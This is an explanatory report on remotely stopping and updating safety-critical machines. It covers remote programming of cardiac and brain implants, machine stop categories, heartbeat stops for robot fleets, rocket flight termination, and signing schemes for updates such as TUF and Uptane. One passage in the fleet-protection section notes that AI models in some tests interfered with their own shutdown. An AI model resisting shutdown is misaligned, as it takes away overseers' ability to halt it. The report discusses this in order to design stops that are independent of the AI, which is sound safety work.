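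Regulators later allowed remote programming of an implant that sits under the skin and records heart rhythms but does not treat the heart. This monitor, LUX-Dx, was the first of its kind with commercial approval for remote reprogramming in the United States, according to *Real-world Characterization and Use of Insertable Cardiac Monitor Remote Programming*. Clinics had reprogrammed the monitors of nearly 25% of the patients in that study, mostly remotely. A doctor might do so because these monitors often raise false alarms.

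A wrong setting could make the monitor miss a dangerous rhythm or overwhelm the clinic with alerts, but the monitor cannot deliver a shock or stop pacing. That probably made remote changes easier for regulators to accept than they would be for a defibrillator.

Brain stimulators send electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and specialists have to adjust the pulses over several visits. Patients often have to go without medication the night before an adjustment, which makes travelling to the visit harder. *Past, Present, and Future of Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that remote programming has been available in China since 2017 for brain stimulators from two companies, PINS and SceneRay.

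Abbott's NeuroSphere Virtual Clinic lets a doctor talk to a patient by video and change the implant's settings during the call. The service covers Abbott's brain stimulators and two types of stimulator for chronic pain. Abbott announced it in the United States on 8 March 2021 (Abbott, 2021). *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* dates the FDA's approval to 2020.

*Rapid development of an integrated remote programming platform for neuromodulation systems* (Silburn, DeBates and colleagues, 2022) explains how Abbott's platform works. Most of the researchers worked for Abbott, so they are well informed but not neutral. The patient starts the session from a controller, either an iPod or their own iPhone. The doctor logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the doctor's and patient's apps authenticate each other through Abbott's server. The doctor's commands travel over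 the internet to the controller, which checks them and passes them to the implant by Bluetooth.

The implant therefore still receives its settings from a device nearby. Pairing a controller requires someone to hold a special magnet against the implant while the controller is within two metres, and each implant accepts only one controller. These requirements prevent a stranger from simply pairing their own controller over the internet.

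This arrangement makes the patient's phone an important target. In the published description, the controller checks the doctor's command before passing on the settings, so an attacker who took over the controller app might bypass that check. The implant would still accept the phone as its legitimate controller. Encryption between the phone and the implant would not help, because it protects messages in transit but not the phone that sends them.

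According to *New Frontiers for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Abbott delivered remote programming as a software update, so patients didn't need surgery for a new implant. Doctors previously had to be with a patient to reprogram the implant, but after the update the same implant could receive settings they had chosen hundreds of miles away. Whether doctors can program an implant remotely can therefore depend on software outside the body.

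### The patient whose stimulator stayed off

One of Abbott's safeguards came partly from a failure in testing. Silburn and colleagues tried a prototype on ten people with Parkinson's disease in Australia, with a second clinician in the room in case something went wrong. During one session, the connection failed while the remote clinician was testing other settings. The prototype was designed to return to the last saved settings, which had the stimulation turned off.

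Within minutes the patient had tremor, stiffness, cramps and foot pain. The clinician in the room switched the stimulation back on, and the symptoms went away without lasting harm. The prototype's recovery function had worked as intended, but its designers had not made sure that the saved settings were safe for the patient.

In the finished product, the system saves the patient's active settings as the fallback at the start of each session, though the doctor can choose different ones. If the connection drops or the patient ends the session early, the implant automatically returns to the fallback. A coloured indicator shows the doctor and patient how reliable the connection is, so the doctor can avoid drastic changes when it is poor.

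This mechanism limits some attacks as well as accidents. Someone who cuts the connection during a session cannot leave the patient with a half-finished adjustment. It would not protect against an attacker who completed a session and saved harmful settings, because the system would treat those as the doctor's final choice.

*Management of Intractable Pain in Patients With Implanted Spinal Cord Stimulation Devices* describes the use in 2020 of another remote system, for people with spinal stimulators for pain. Either the patient or the person programming the device could use its emergency shutdown. The system also backed up instructions and could restore settings offline, but the study warned that a lost connection or a badly chosen setting might still cause serious harm. It recommended having a caregiver with the patient during programming.

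In the first four weeks after the launch of Abbott's service, 797 of 858 sessions (about 93%) connected at the first attempt, 47 connected after one or more retries, and 14 never connected. That is reliable enough for routine adjustments, because a patient can try again the next day, but it would be poor for an emergency stop, where even one failed attempt could matter.

### Europe and the international forum

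Other regulators have accepted some of the same products. Silburn and colleagues report that Abbott's service received approval from Australia's regulator and a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. Abbott launched it in both markets in October 2021. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* covers patients at 23 European centres who received LUX-Dx monitors between October 2022 and December 2024.

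The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published security guidance in March 2020. The FDA says its recommendations generally agree with that guidance or go further. American quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard, since February 2026. Manufacturers can therefore reuse much of their work in several countries, but approvals from different countries are not fully independent evidence that a design is secure, because they are based on similar principles.

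### What an authorisation proves

A regulator authorises a device when it finds the manufacturer's evidence adequate, but an authorised device can still be vulnerable to attack. The FDA states that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". St. Jude's pacemakers and Medtronic's defibrillators were lawfully on the market when researchers found security weaknesses in them. The FDA now asks for much more evidence than it did when those devices appeared, but it can only judge a new device against foreseeable attacks.

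An FDA-authorised device also comes with no estimate of how often its defences will fail, because the agency considers past incidents and statistical models unable to show how likely an attack is. It recommends judging how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how much harm could follow. This is more sensible than relying on a guess like Zweibel's one in a billion.

Manufacturers are supposed to support their claims with security testing. The FDA recommends penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device, and asks for reports that state how independent the testers were, how long they worked and what they found. A long test by outside experts is much better evidence than a short one by the team that built the device, but either could support an application. The public usually can't see the reports, so it can't tell which kind of evidence persuaded the agency.

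The published evidence for Abbott's service is mainly about usability and reliability. Silburn and colleagues describe the security design in some detail, but their results cover patients' symptoms, users' mistakes and failed connections, not attempts to break in. They conclude that none of the failed usability tasks could have led to harm, but they also report that two failures by patients could have done so if the patients had been unable to adjust their treatment.

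A design that was adequate when it was authorised can also weaken over time. The FDA warns that known weaknesses are likely to become easier to exploit as a device ages. It therefore recommends that manufacturers track what share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed, how long each fix took to develop and how long it took to reach the devices in use. The last figure may matter most for an implant whose firmware a clinic has to update in person, because the patient is not protected until the fix is installed.

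## Is stopping always safe, and what should happen when the link is lost?

A heart implant is usually safest when it keeps working, but a factory robot arm is usually safest when it stops, which limits how much robot makers can borrow from medicine. A pacemaker that loses contact with every other device keeps pacing, and the patient is unharmed. If a robot arm lost contact with its controller and kept moving, it could crush someone, whereas if it stopped, the factory would lose only some production.

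Many robots are somewhere between the two. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the operator wanted to protect. A car can brake almost anywhere, but if it stops in a live lane, the next driver may run into it. A drone whose motors stop 50 metres up hits the ground about three seconds later, at roughly 110 kilometres per hour (ignoring air resistance). A robot lifting a patient out of bed must not let go, but it can't freeze either, because the patient may be in pain or struggling to breathe.

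An operator who presses "stop" therefore relies on the designers' earlier decisions about whether the motors keep their power, where the machine comes to rest, and what happens to anything it is holding.

### Three categories of stop

Machine safety standards sort stops into three categories by what happens to the machine's power. In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately loses power to its actuators, the parts that make it move. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls this an uncontrolled stop, since nothing guides the machine while it comes to rest. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses power to brake in a controlled way and loses power only once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, it brakes the same way but keeps its power afterwards.

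A category 0 stop needs the least equipment, so it can work even when the control software has failed. Category 1 is gentler, and often quicker for a heavy machine, but the controls have to keep working until the machine is still. Category 2 lets the machine hold its position or its load, but a fault could set it moving again, so something has to monitor it. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes a version for robots that share space with workers. Sensors keep checking the area around the stationary robot, and any movement there triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop.

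The international standard for emergency stops allows categories 0 and 1 but not 2, so a machine must end up without power. This suits a press or a saw. But the standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2015), and the European Union's new machinery regulation makes a similar exception. Where an emergency stop is required, it must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may set off protective movements, such as rollers opening to free a trapped hand.

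Robot makers differ on what even an emergency stop button should do. According to ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, a manual for a mobile robot, the drive motors stop at once but keep their torque so that the robot doesn't slide down a slope. If the robot had no mechanical brake, cutting all power on a hill would let it roll.

### Why a reset must not restart the machine

Someone who releases an emergency stop may not be able to see everyone near the machine, such as a colleague still reaching inside to free a jammed part. The European Union therefore requires that releasing the stop only permit a restart, not cause one. An engineer quoted in the trade magazine Control Design says that a person usually resets the stop by hand, then starts the machine with a separate, intentional command.

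This is harder to achieve in a robot that pursues goals. Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide to a university research robot, warns that a navigation goal may remain active after the stop, so the robot may set off for its earlier destination as soon as someone resets it. The guide tells users to clear the surroundings before the reset and, if in doubt, to restart the navigation software. It would be safer for the robot to discard its goal whenever a person stops it, or at least to ask before resuming.

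The person who clears a remote stop may be in another city and see only part of the scene. Restart commands should also have stricter checks than stop commands, at least for machines that are safe standing still. An attacker who can only stop such a machine causes a delay, but one who can restart it might injure someone who has just walked up to help.

### Robots that have to balance

Legged robots fit the stop categories poorly. On a legged robot from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, the emergency stop makes every joint resist movement and ignore further commands. According to the company's *Emergency Stop & Recovery*, the robot may then lose its posture and settle to the ground under gravity. The resistance slows the fall, which is much better than letting the legs go limp. Even so, a humanoid as tall as an adult could hit someone standing nearby, while a low four-legged robot has only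 a short distance to fall.

A humanoid could instead crouch or sit down before its power goes off, as a category 1 stop. This takes time, during which the robot is still moving near people. It also needs working balance software, which may be what has failed. A sensible design would probably try the controlled descent first and fall back on stiffened joints if the robot can no longer control its balance. People would still have to keep at least a body's length away.

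The 2025 revision of the main international standard for industrial robots covers stopping in more detail than before, with separate clauses for normal, operational and emergency stops (ISO, 2025), but it does not solve this problem. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, explains that the new "normal stop" should halt the robot safely, for example without accidentally releasing its load, and should discourage people from misusing the emergency stop. This is useful because a worker with only one stop button will press it for every small problem, even when the robot is holding something heavy.

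The revision also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists new sections on cybersecurity and on local and remote control. However, ISO limits the standard to industrial environments and excludes airborne robots, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach, such as delivery robots. A separate standard for service robots, which considers physical contact with people, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to ISO.

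Humanoids in factories will get their own standard. A proposal published by MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, explained that self-balancing robots were already at work, but the standard for driverless trucks excluded them and the one for industrial robots did not cover the risks of moving around. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says development began in July 2025. The company, which takes part in the work, describes the central problem as how to design safety systems for machines that can lose their stability.

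By June 2026 ISO had a committee draft of a standard for robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels. This is an early stage, and experts can still change the requirements. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. So there is no settled international rule yet for how a humanoid should stop, and the coming one is for industrial sites, not homes or pavements.

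Prather reports in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that an IEEE study group that spent 18 months on humanoids called for new ways to test their stability and how they fall. Such tests may help more than a general rule about power. A buyer needs to know how long a robot takes to sit down, how often it fails to, and how far from its feet it can land when it falls.

### Where a car or a drone should come to rest

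SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane or make a longer manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder.

The meaning of "minimal" therefore depends on what the car can still do. If its steering has failed, braking in the lane may be the best remaining choice. A car that has only lost its connection can still sense its surroundings and steer, so it should normally be able to leave the lane first. If the unofficial account of the Wuhan robotaxis is right, their rule was the same for both cases. Stopping at once is easier to build and test, which may explain why a designer would choose it, but it shifts much of the risk to other drivers.

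A drone can't safely switch off in the air. When drones lose their radio link, they commonly hover, land where they are, or fly back to where they took off. But hovering uses up the battery, landing may put the drone on a motorway or in a lake, and a crane may block the route back. An operator can choose the best response before each flight, when there is time to look at a map.

A robot that is holding a patient needs to shut down in steps. It could lower the patient onto the nearest support, release its grip and only then cut the power. The European Union's machinery regulation requires that nothing a machine holds falls because of a power cut or a lost connection. But the patient still has to be put down safely, so a carer should also be able to lower them by hand.

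### Stopping on command or stopping on silence

A machine can wait for a stop command, or it can stop when it no longer receives a regular heartbeat signal. The second design resembles the brakes on lorry trailers. *Ways to stop vehicles from moving*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes trailer brakes that lock when the air hose to the cab disconnects, so a trailer that comes loose in a crash brakes without needing a command.

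The European Union's older rule, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), required every machine with wireless control to stop automatically when it did not receive correct control signals, including when communication was lost. For wireless control, the new regulation instead requires that a failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. This seems better for mobile robots because it could allow a robot to finish crossing the road. But the new regulation keeps a heartbeat rule for remote-controlled mobile machinery, which must stop automatically and immediately if no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time.

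Suppose a company has 1,000 robots working around the clock, and each needs one remote stop a year. Each robot is offline 0.1% of the time, or about 44 minutes a month, spread over five outages that average nearly nine minutes each.

If the robots stop only on command, a stop needed during an outage will fail. If the company needs 1,000 stops a year and the robot has a 0.1% chance of being offline each time, it should expect about one failed stop a year.

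If the robots stop as soon as the heartbeat ends, a needed stop almost never fails, because an offline robot is already standing still. But every outage also causes a stop. If each of 1,000 robots has five outages a month, that makes 60,000 unneeded stops a year, or about 164 a day.

On these figures, the heartbeat is worth having only if a failed stop does more than 60,000 times as much harm as an unneeded one. That could well be true of a robot with a cutting tool in a fenced yard, where an unneeded stop means losing a few minutes of work. It is less likely to be true of a delivery robot. If just one in a hundred unneeded stops happened on a crossing, the company would have 600 robots a year stopped in the road.

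The estimate of one failed stop is probably too low because it assumes that outages are no more likely when a robot needs stopping than at other times. A crowd outside a stadium, for example, can overload the mobile network just as a robot approaches the crowd. If robots were ten times as likely to be offline when they needed stopping, the company would have about ten failed stops a year. The 60,000 unneeded stops may also be clustered, since a failure at the network provider could halt all 1,000 robots at once.

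### What an attacker gains by blocking the link

A robot that stops only on command keeps running if someone blocks its link. The operator can see that the robot has disconnected but may be unable to do anything about it.

A robot that needs a heartbeat signal to keep running halts when the link is lost, so the harm depends on how many links an attacker can block. A jammer can typically reach only nearby robots, but an attacker who disables the company's server could halt the whole fleet.

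Authenticating the heartbeat doesn't prevent this, but it is still necessary. Otherwise an attacker could block the real signal and send a false one, keeping the robot moving while the operator believed it had stopped. The heartbeat would then make the robot harder to stop than if the operator had known the link was unreliable.

### Waiting, slowing down and finishing the crossing

The simplest improvement is to wait briefly before stopping. If four out of five outages last less than ten seconds, a fleet whose robots wait ten seconds would make only 12,000 unneeded stops a year. In each outage, a robot would move for at most ten seconds without anyone able to stop it, or at most ten minutes a year. The chance that a needed stop falls in that time is about 1 in 50,000, so with 1,000 needed stops a year, this would happen in the fleet about once every 50 years. Even then, the robot would halt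 by itself within ten seconds.

| When the robot stops | Needed stops that fail or come late, per year | Unneeded stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only on command | about 1 | none |
| As soon as the heartbeat ends | almost none | 60,000 |
| After ten seconds without a heartbeat | at most about 0.02 | 12,000 |

Waiting ten seconds before stopping is riskier near people than it appears from the table, because a robot moving at five metres per second, roughly the top speed of the newest Serve Robotics machines, covers 50 metres in that time. A determined attacker can also still force a stop by blocking the link for longer than ten seconds. If most outages lasted several minutes, a ten-second wait would prevent very few stops.

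Slowing down makes the wait much safer. If the robot drops to one metre per second after the first second of silence, it covers about 14 metres in the ten seconds instead of 50. Kinetic energy falls with the square of speed, so at one metre per second the robot would hit a pedestrian with a twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at five. People also have more time to get out of its way.

On-board rules can then determine where the robot stops. A delivery robot that loses its link could finish the crossing it is on, pull up beside a wall and start no new crossing until the link returns. An attacker could still delay the robot but could no longer strand it in the road by cutting the link. The robot would need to detect where it is, and its automatic braking for obstacles should take priority over the rule, or it might drive into someone while finishing the crossing.

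The European Union's regulation takes a similar approach to autonomous mobile machinery. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. The supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through cameras. But the regulation bars the machine from operating when the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost link counts as inactive, this amounts to a heartbeat rule, and the designer has to decide how the machine gets to a safe place before it stops operating.

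Robots that stop because of a lost link also need a way to start again. If a remote operator spent two minutes checking each of the 164 daily stops in the invented fleet, the checks would take about five and a half hours a day. The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without a person if this causes no hazard. That is reasonable after a short outage, but a robot that someone stopped deliberately should stay stopped when its connection returns, so it has to record why it stopped.

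Makers can test all this before they deploy a robot. Feng and colleagues propose measuring recovery by introducing faults on purpose, then recording how often the robot's fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes. For a delivery robot, this would mean cutting the link halfway across a road, on a slope and in a crowd, because a test in an empty car park would reveal little about how the robot copes in those situations.

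### A stop that bystanders can use

A physical stop button on the robot doesn't need a link. Many robots have one, but the people nearest to a robot in a public place may not know where the button is. On the Rainbow Robotics machine it is at the rear, so someone the robot is approaching would have to get behind it to press the button.

ThreeHalves, a planned rescue and forestry robot, attracted attention in July 2026 because its maker tells strangers how to disable it. Satyress, a Californian start-up, designed the centaur-like robot, which has four legs, is about seven feet (2.1 metres) tall and can carry a chainsaw. A person nearby steers it with a joystick. The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top* reports that the robot has an emergency stop button on its stomach and air reservoirs in its chest and on its back. If the air pressure drops, pins lock all its joints, so losing air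 stops the machine, as it does with the trailer brakes.

Anyone can cause that loss by piercing a reservoir. The company's graphics mark the weak points and show a knife and a gun, according to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers "superpowers" for dangerous jobs*. A representative told The Debrief that no control system, autonomous or human-operated, can be guaranteed never to have a problem, and that the company was looking for solutions outside software.

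That reasoning is sound. Puncturing an air tank works even when the radio is jammed or an attacker has rewritten the software. It requires no credential, but an attacker can't do it from far away. The same is true of using a magnet to suspend an implant's shocks, but unlike the magnet's effect, the damage to the tank lasts until someone repairs it.

The details are less convincing. A person has to come within reach of the robot's arms to press a button on its stomach. A shot could miss and hit someone else, and ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026), which carries a Newsweek report, points out that firing at a malfunctioning robot may not be legal. Locking the joints doesn't necessarily stop the saw, and the company's pictures include a petrol-driven one. The robot is less likely to topple with four legs than with two, but it might still fall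 if it locked mid-step.

Nobody has tested any of this on a working machine. FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* describes a half-built prototype that two people are developing as a side project, and Satyress told The Debrief that a commercial version was more than two years away. A pull cord at the back that vents the air, for example, would keep most of the benefit without a weapon.

Satyress has also limited where the robot can go. The robot's wide horns slow it down in ordinary doorways, and the company can fit larger horns that prevent it from getting through. Neither the operator nor an attacker can remove such a limit by remote command.

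### Rockets that end their own flights

In rocketry, a machine can take over the decision to stop. For decades, safety officers on the ground tracked each launch and sent a radio command to destroy the rocket if it strayed towards people. A rocket in flight can't halt, so the safest option may be to destroy it over empty sea. The officers needed reliable tracking data and a working command link until the danger had passed.

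On 25 May 2017, safety officials ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after launch because ground equipment had stopped receiving the rocket's data. Rocket Lab later said the rocket had been flying as planned and that a contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly. Stopping the flight was the cautious choice because the officials could not see where the rocket was, but it was still a wrongful stop.

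SpaceX had already begun to rely on an alternative in February 2017, when it launched a Falcon 9 from Florida with an autonomous flight termination system as its main protection. Before launch, engineers load the limits of a safe flight into an on-board computer. The computer works out the rocket's position from its own sensors and satellite navigation, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses a limit. It doesn't need a command from the ground, so an attacker can't interfere with it by blocking or forging one.

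An attack is still possible, but the attacker would have to interfere with the navigation signals or change the limits before launch. An on-board decision also doesn't guarantee that the stop will work. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

A rocket is also an unusually easy case for on-board rules, because engineers can draw a line on a map months ahead and calculate where the debris would land. They can set similar limits on a robot's speed, its tilt, the force in its arms and the streets it may enter, and a small computer separate from the main AI system could enforce those limits even if the AI misbehaved. But a delivery robot that mistakes a crowd for open pavement may be within all of those limits as it drives into people, and the only person who notices may be an operator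 in another city.

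## How can stop and update commands be protected across a fleet?

A robot is easiest to protect when it has two separate remote channels. One can only stop the robot, and a single person can use it within seconds. The other can change the robot's software, but only after several people approve. An attacker who steals credentials for the stop channel can halt robots but cannot steer or reprogram them.

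### A stop that cannot steer

Functional safety engineers design protections that must work even when other parts of a machine fail, and they usually keep the stop separate from the controls. On a typical industrial robot arm, the emergency stop button connects to a safety relay or a small safety controller, not to the computer that plans the arm's movements. The relay can cut power to the motors but can't control how they move. It normally has two channels, so one stuck contact can't prevent a stop. Current flows through both channels during normal operation, so a cut cable also stops the arm.

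A remote stop can use the same circuit. A separate receiver checks that the command is genuine and then opens the circuit, as the button would. An attacker who takes over the main computer can drive the robot, but the receiver can still stop it. Taking over only the receiver lets an attacker cause wrongful stops or block real ones, but not drive the robot.

This separation matters more when an AI model controls the robot. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to make the robot do what they want by corrupting information the model relies on, without breaking into a motor controller. A stop command that passed through the same model might fail for the same reason. In some tests, AI models have also interfered with their own shutdown, so a stop command should work regardless of what the model does.

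Shared parts can undo the separation. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) write in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* that the networks inside cars have no built-in security, so one compromised unit can impersonate another. If a robot's internal network is similar, its stop circuit needs its own wiring. Figge (2026) assumes that some component in a car will eventually be compromised, which is a sensible assumption for robots too.

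The stop receiver also has software, and whoever can rewrite it controls the stop. A maker can prevent this by not allowing remote updates to the receiver, but then a technician has to visit every robot to fix a flaw. That is tolerable only if the receiver is simple enough to need very few fixes.

In a humanoid, the safety controller could signal the main computer to sit the robot down, then stiffen the robot's joints after a few seconds whether or not it has sat down. A drone has to be steered to land, so its backup would have to be a second flight controller, and anyone who took over that controller could fly the drone.

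### Why updates are the more dangerous power

A wrongful stop usually ends when someone restarts the robot, but a malicious update stays installed and may do nothing suspicious for weeks.

Attackers have often broken into the servers that distribute software. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) lists 17 organisations and projects whose servers had been compromised at least once, including Microsoft, Adobe and GitHub. In one case, a download server distributed an altered version of phpMyAdmin, a database management tool, that gave attackers access to the machines where it was installed.

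Digital signatures protect updates only until someone steals the maker's signing key. The thief can then sign anything, for every device at once. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that the update systems of their day had little or no defence against such a theft.

### How The Update Framework divides the power to sign

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an openly published design that grew out of that work and out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity network. Its designers assume that someone will eventually steal a key, and try to make each key worth as little as possible to a thief. They split the job of vouching for an update among four roles, each with its own keys:

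- The targets role signs a list of approved files. For each file, the list gives the size and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- The snapshot role signs a record of which lists are current, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
- The timestamp role signs, at short intervals, a brief statement of which snapshot is the latest.
- The root role signs the list of keys that all the roles may use, and can replace any of them.

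A device leaves the factory with the root role's public keys, which let it check signatures but not make them. When it checks for an update, it verifies all four signed files, downloads the update, and compares the update's hash with the approved one. It installs nothing if any check fails.

A thief could do more harm with some keys than with others, so the keys need different protection. An automated server has to sign the timestamp many times a week, so the timestamp key stays online, where a thief is most likely to get it. The root keys should stay offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe. The Update Framework's specification forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to approve files.

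Every signed file also has an expiry date. Without one, an attacker who controlled the network could keep sending a robot last year's validly signed files, and the robot would have no way to detect that a repair existed. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp file expires quickly so that devices soon detect such interference. The attacker can still block the update, just as a jammer can block a stop command, but not without the robot detecting it.

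A role can also require signatures from several keys. If the targets role requires signatures from three of its four keys, a thief with one of them can't approve anything. A thief with the timestamp key can't approve new software either, because the device still requires the targets role's signatures. At worst, that thief could hide new updates until the other files expire.

*Diplomat* (2016) describes a related design in which one role can delegate to another the right to sign only certain files. It estimates that this design could protect more than 99% of the users of PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, even if an attacker controlled the site unnoticed for a month. The estimate is based on past download requests to PyPI and was not tested against a real attacker.

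### Two repositories for one car

A car may contain more than 100 small computers from many suppliers, and they have to work together. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore developed Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles. A robot has a similar structure, with separate controllers for its joints, battery and sensors.

Uptane uses two repositories, which are servers that hold software or instructions about it. People run the Image repository and sign approved software with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or every month. The Director repository is automated and online. It looks up what a particular car has installed and signs instructions naming the software each of the car's computers should install next.

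Suppose a supplier signs new software for a brake controller and delivers it to the carmaker, which checks it and adds it to the Image repository. When a car next reports its installed versions, the Director instructs the brake controller to install the new one. The car's main computer downloads the software and checks that it matches the records in both repositories. The brake controller then repeats the check itself, in case an attacker has taken over the main computer.

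Someone who breaks into the Director can therefore choose among approved programs but can't add a new one. That choice can still be dangerous, because two approved versions may not work together.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | What the attacker still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| The network, but no keys | Block or delay updates | Alter the software |
| The Director's online keys | Install approved versions that clash | Install software of their own |
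| Those keys, a supplier's keys, and the Image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys | Install malicious software on that supplier's parts | Do the same to other suppliers' parts |
| Enough root keys for both repositories | Replace all the other keys and take over | Very little |

The second row has an important exception. Some small computers are too weak to run the full check, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's list of files. An attacker who has the Director's keys and has also taken over the car's main computer can get these small computers to accept malicious software. In a robot, the cheap controllers closest to the motors may be the ones too weak to run the full check.

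### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose a company gives three people a key each. An attacker has a 1% chance per year of stealing or otherwise gaining use of each key, and each person is unreachable 5% of the time. If these risks are independent across the three people, the company can calculate what happens under each rule.

If any one of the three keyholders may act alone, an attacker needs only one key. The chance that all three keys stay safe for a year is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so the chance of misuse is about 3%. The chance that all three keyholders are unreachable at once, leaving nobody able to act, is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01%.

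If two of the three people must agree, an attacker needs at least two keys. There are three possible pairs, and the chance of an attacker getting both keys in any one pair is about 0.01 × 0.01, so the total chance is about 0.03%. But the company can't act when two or more people are away, which is about 0.7% of the time. If all three must agree, the chance of misuse falls to one in a million, but the company can't act 14% of the time.

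| Who must agree | Yearly chance of misuse | Time when the company can't act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | about 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

A fleet of 1,000 robots might need 1,000 remote stops a year. If any one of three people can stop a robot, about one stop fails every eight years because nobody answers. If two of the three must agree, about seven stops fail every year, and if all three must agree, about 143 fail.

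So each year, a second signature on stops prevents about 0.03 misuses but causes about seven stops to fail. It is worthwhile only if one misuse does as much harm as roughly 240 failed stops. A stolen key that halts a single delivery robot does far less harm than that, but one that halts all 1,000 robots at once, some of them on crossings, might do that much.

Unlike stop commands, software updates can usually wait. A company that releases one update a month and requires two of three signatures would have to postpone an update about once in 11 years. The requirement would cut the annual chance that an attacker can reprogram the fleet from 3% to 0.03%. Requiring all three signatures would delay one or two updates a year. More seriously, if one person permanently lost a key, the company couldn't sign any updates until it had replaced that key.

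Restart commands need a level of protection between those for stop and update commands. One operator who has looked at the scene should be able to restart one robot, since a fleet may need many restarts a day. Restarting hundreds of robots after a deliberate stop should require a second person's approval, because whatever made them dangerous may still be there.

For a drone in flight, the argument for letting one person act holds only if "stop" means a controlled landing.

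A company can also add key holders. If a command needs signatures from any five of eight holders, the yearly chance of misuse falls to about 1 in 180 million, and the company is unable to act only 0.04% of the time. In theory, both figures are better than under a two-of-three rule. Uptane's deployment guidance gives the same five-of-eight rule as an example for root keys, and three of four for approving software.

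### When the key holders share a weakness

These figures depend on the key holders being independent, which colleagues rarely are. They may use the same brand of security key, log in through the same company account, and open the same phishing email. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance per year of a single event that exposes everyone's key. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.03% to 0.13% if two of three must agree, and from 0.0001% to about 0.1%, a thousand times as high, if all three must agree. Under the five-of-eight rule it is also about 0.1%, so the five extra key holders add almost no protection against this kind of event.

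Shared weaknesses also make stops less reliable. If all three people need the same login service and it is down 0.1% of the time, the share of time when the company can't stop a robot rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Giving people different equipment, offices and routes to the robots may therefore help more than adding a fourth or fifth signature.

Uptane's guidance allows each of the Director's automated roles to use a single key, because an attacker who broke into the server could use all the keys stored there, however many there were.

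Three honest signers with secure keys may still all approve a bad file if an attacker slips malicious code into the software before they sign it. Uptane's standard treats this problem as out of scope and suggests combining Uptane with tools that protect the build process. In *CHAINIAC*, Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues propose a decentralised system for releasing software that has no single point of failure, partly because several parties verify the build. This is safer than having three signers trust one build server, although the verifiers could still all overlook a harmful line in the original code.

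### Updating a few robots first

A staged rollout sends an update to a few machines before the rest. Uptane's guidance recommends trying new software on reserved vehicles before releasing it to customers. Test machines can also accept software with fewer signatures. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation from the device software company Foundries.io, describes a setup in which test devices require one signature and production devices require two.

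The first group must be large enough, and the wait long enough, to reveal the fault. Suppose an update gives each robot a 1% chance per day of failing. A group of ten robots would have about a 10% chance of showing a failure in a day. A group of a hundred would almost certainly show one within a week, with about seven failures if nobody intervened earlier. If the company updated all 1,000 robots at once, it would see about ten failures on the first day, and the whole fleet would have the fault.

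An attacker can write software that behaves normally for a month, so a staged rollout protects much better against mistakes than against sabotage. It also delays urgent repairs. If attackers are already using a flaw, a week of testing leaves most of the fleet exposed, so the company may reasonably shorten the testing.

If the first group fails, the company will want to go back to the previous version without letting attackers do the same. Uptane handles this by giving each piece of software a number called a release counter. A computer rejects software whose counter is lower than that of the software it already has. The guidance advises raising the counter only when it is critical that nobody go back, such as after a security fix. Ordinary updates share a number, so the company can reverse them easily. To reverse a security fix, people have to sign again with offline keys, which is slow on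 purpose.

A company can apply the same caution to stops by limiting fleet commands. It might let one operator stop up to 20 robots an hour and require a second person's approval to stop more. In the fleet of 1,000, a thief with one key would then need 12 hours to cause 240 wrongful stops. Even if each wrongful stop did as much harm as a failed one, the company would have that long to notice the theft and cancel the key before the limit turned out worse than requiring a second signature on every stop.

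When a flaw makes the whole fleet dangerous, though, 20 an hour is far too slow. The company needs to find two people quickly, so it could let any two of five people order a fleet-wide stop. On the same assumptions, fewer than two would be available about 0.003% of the time, and the yearly chance of misuse would be about 0.1%.

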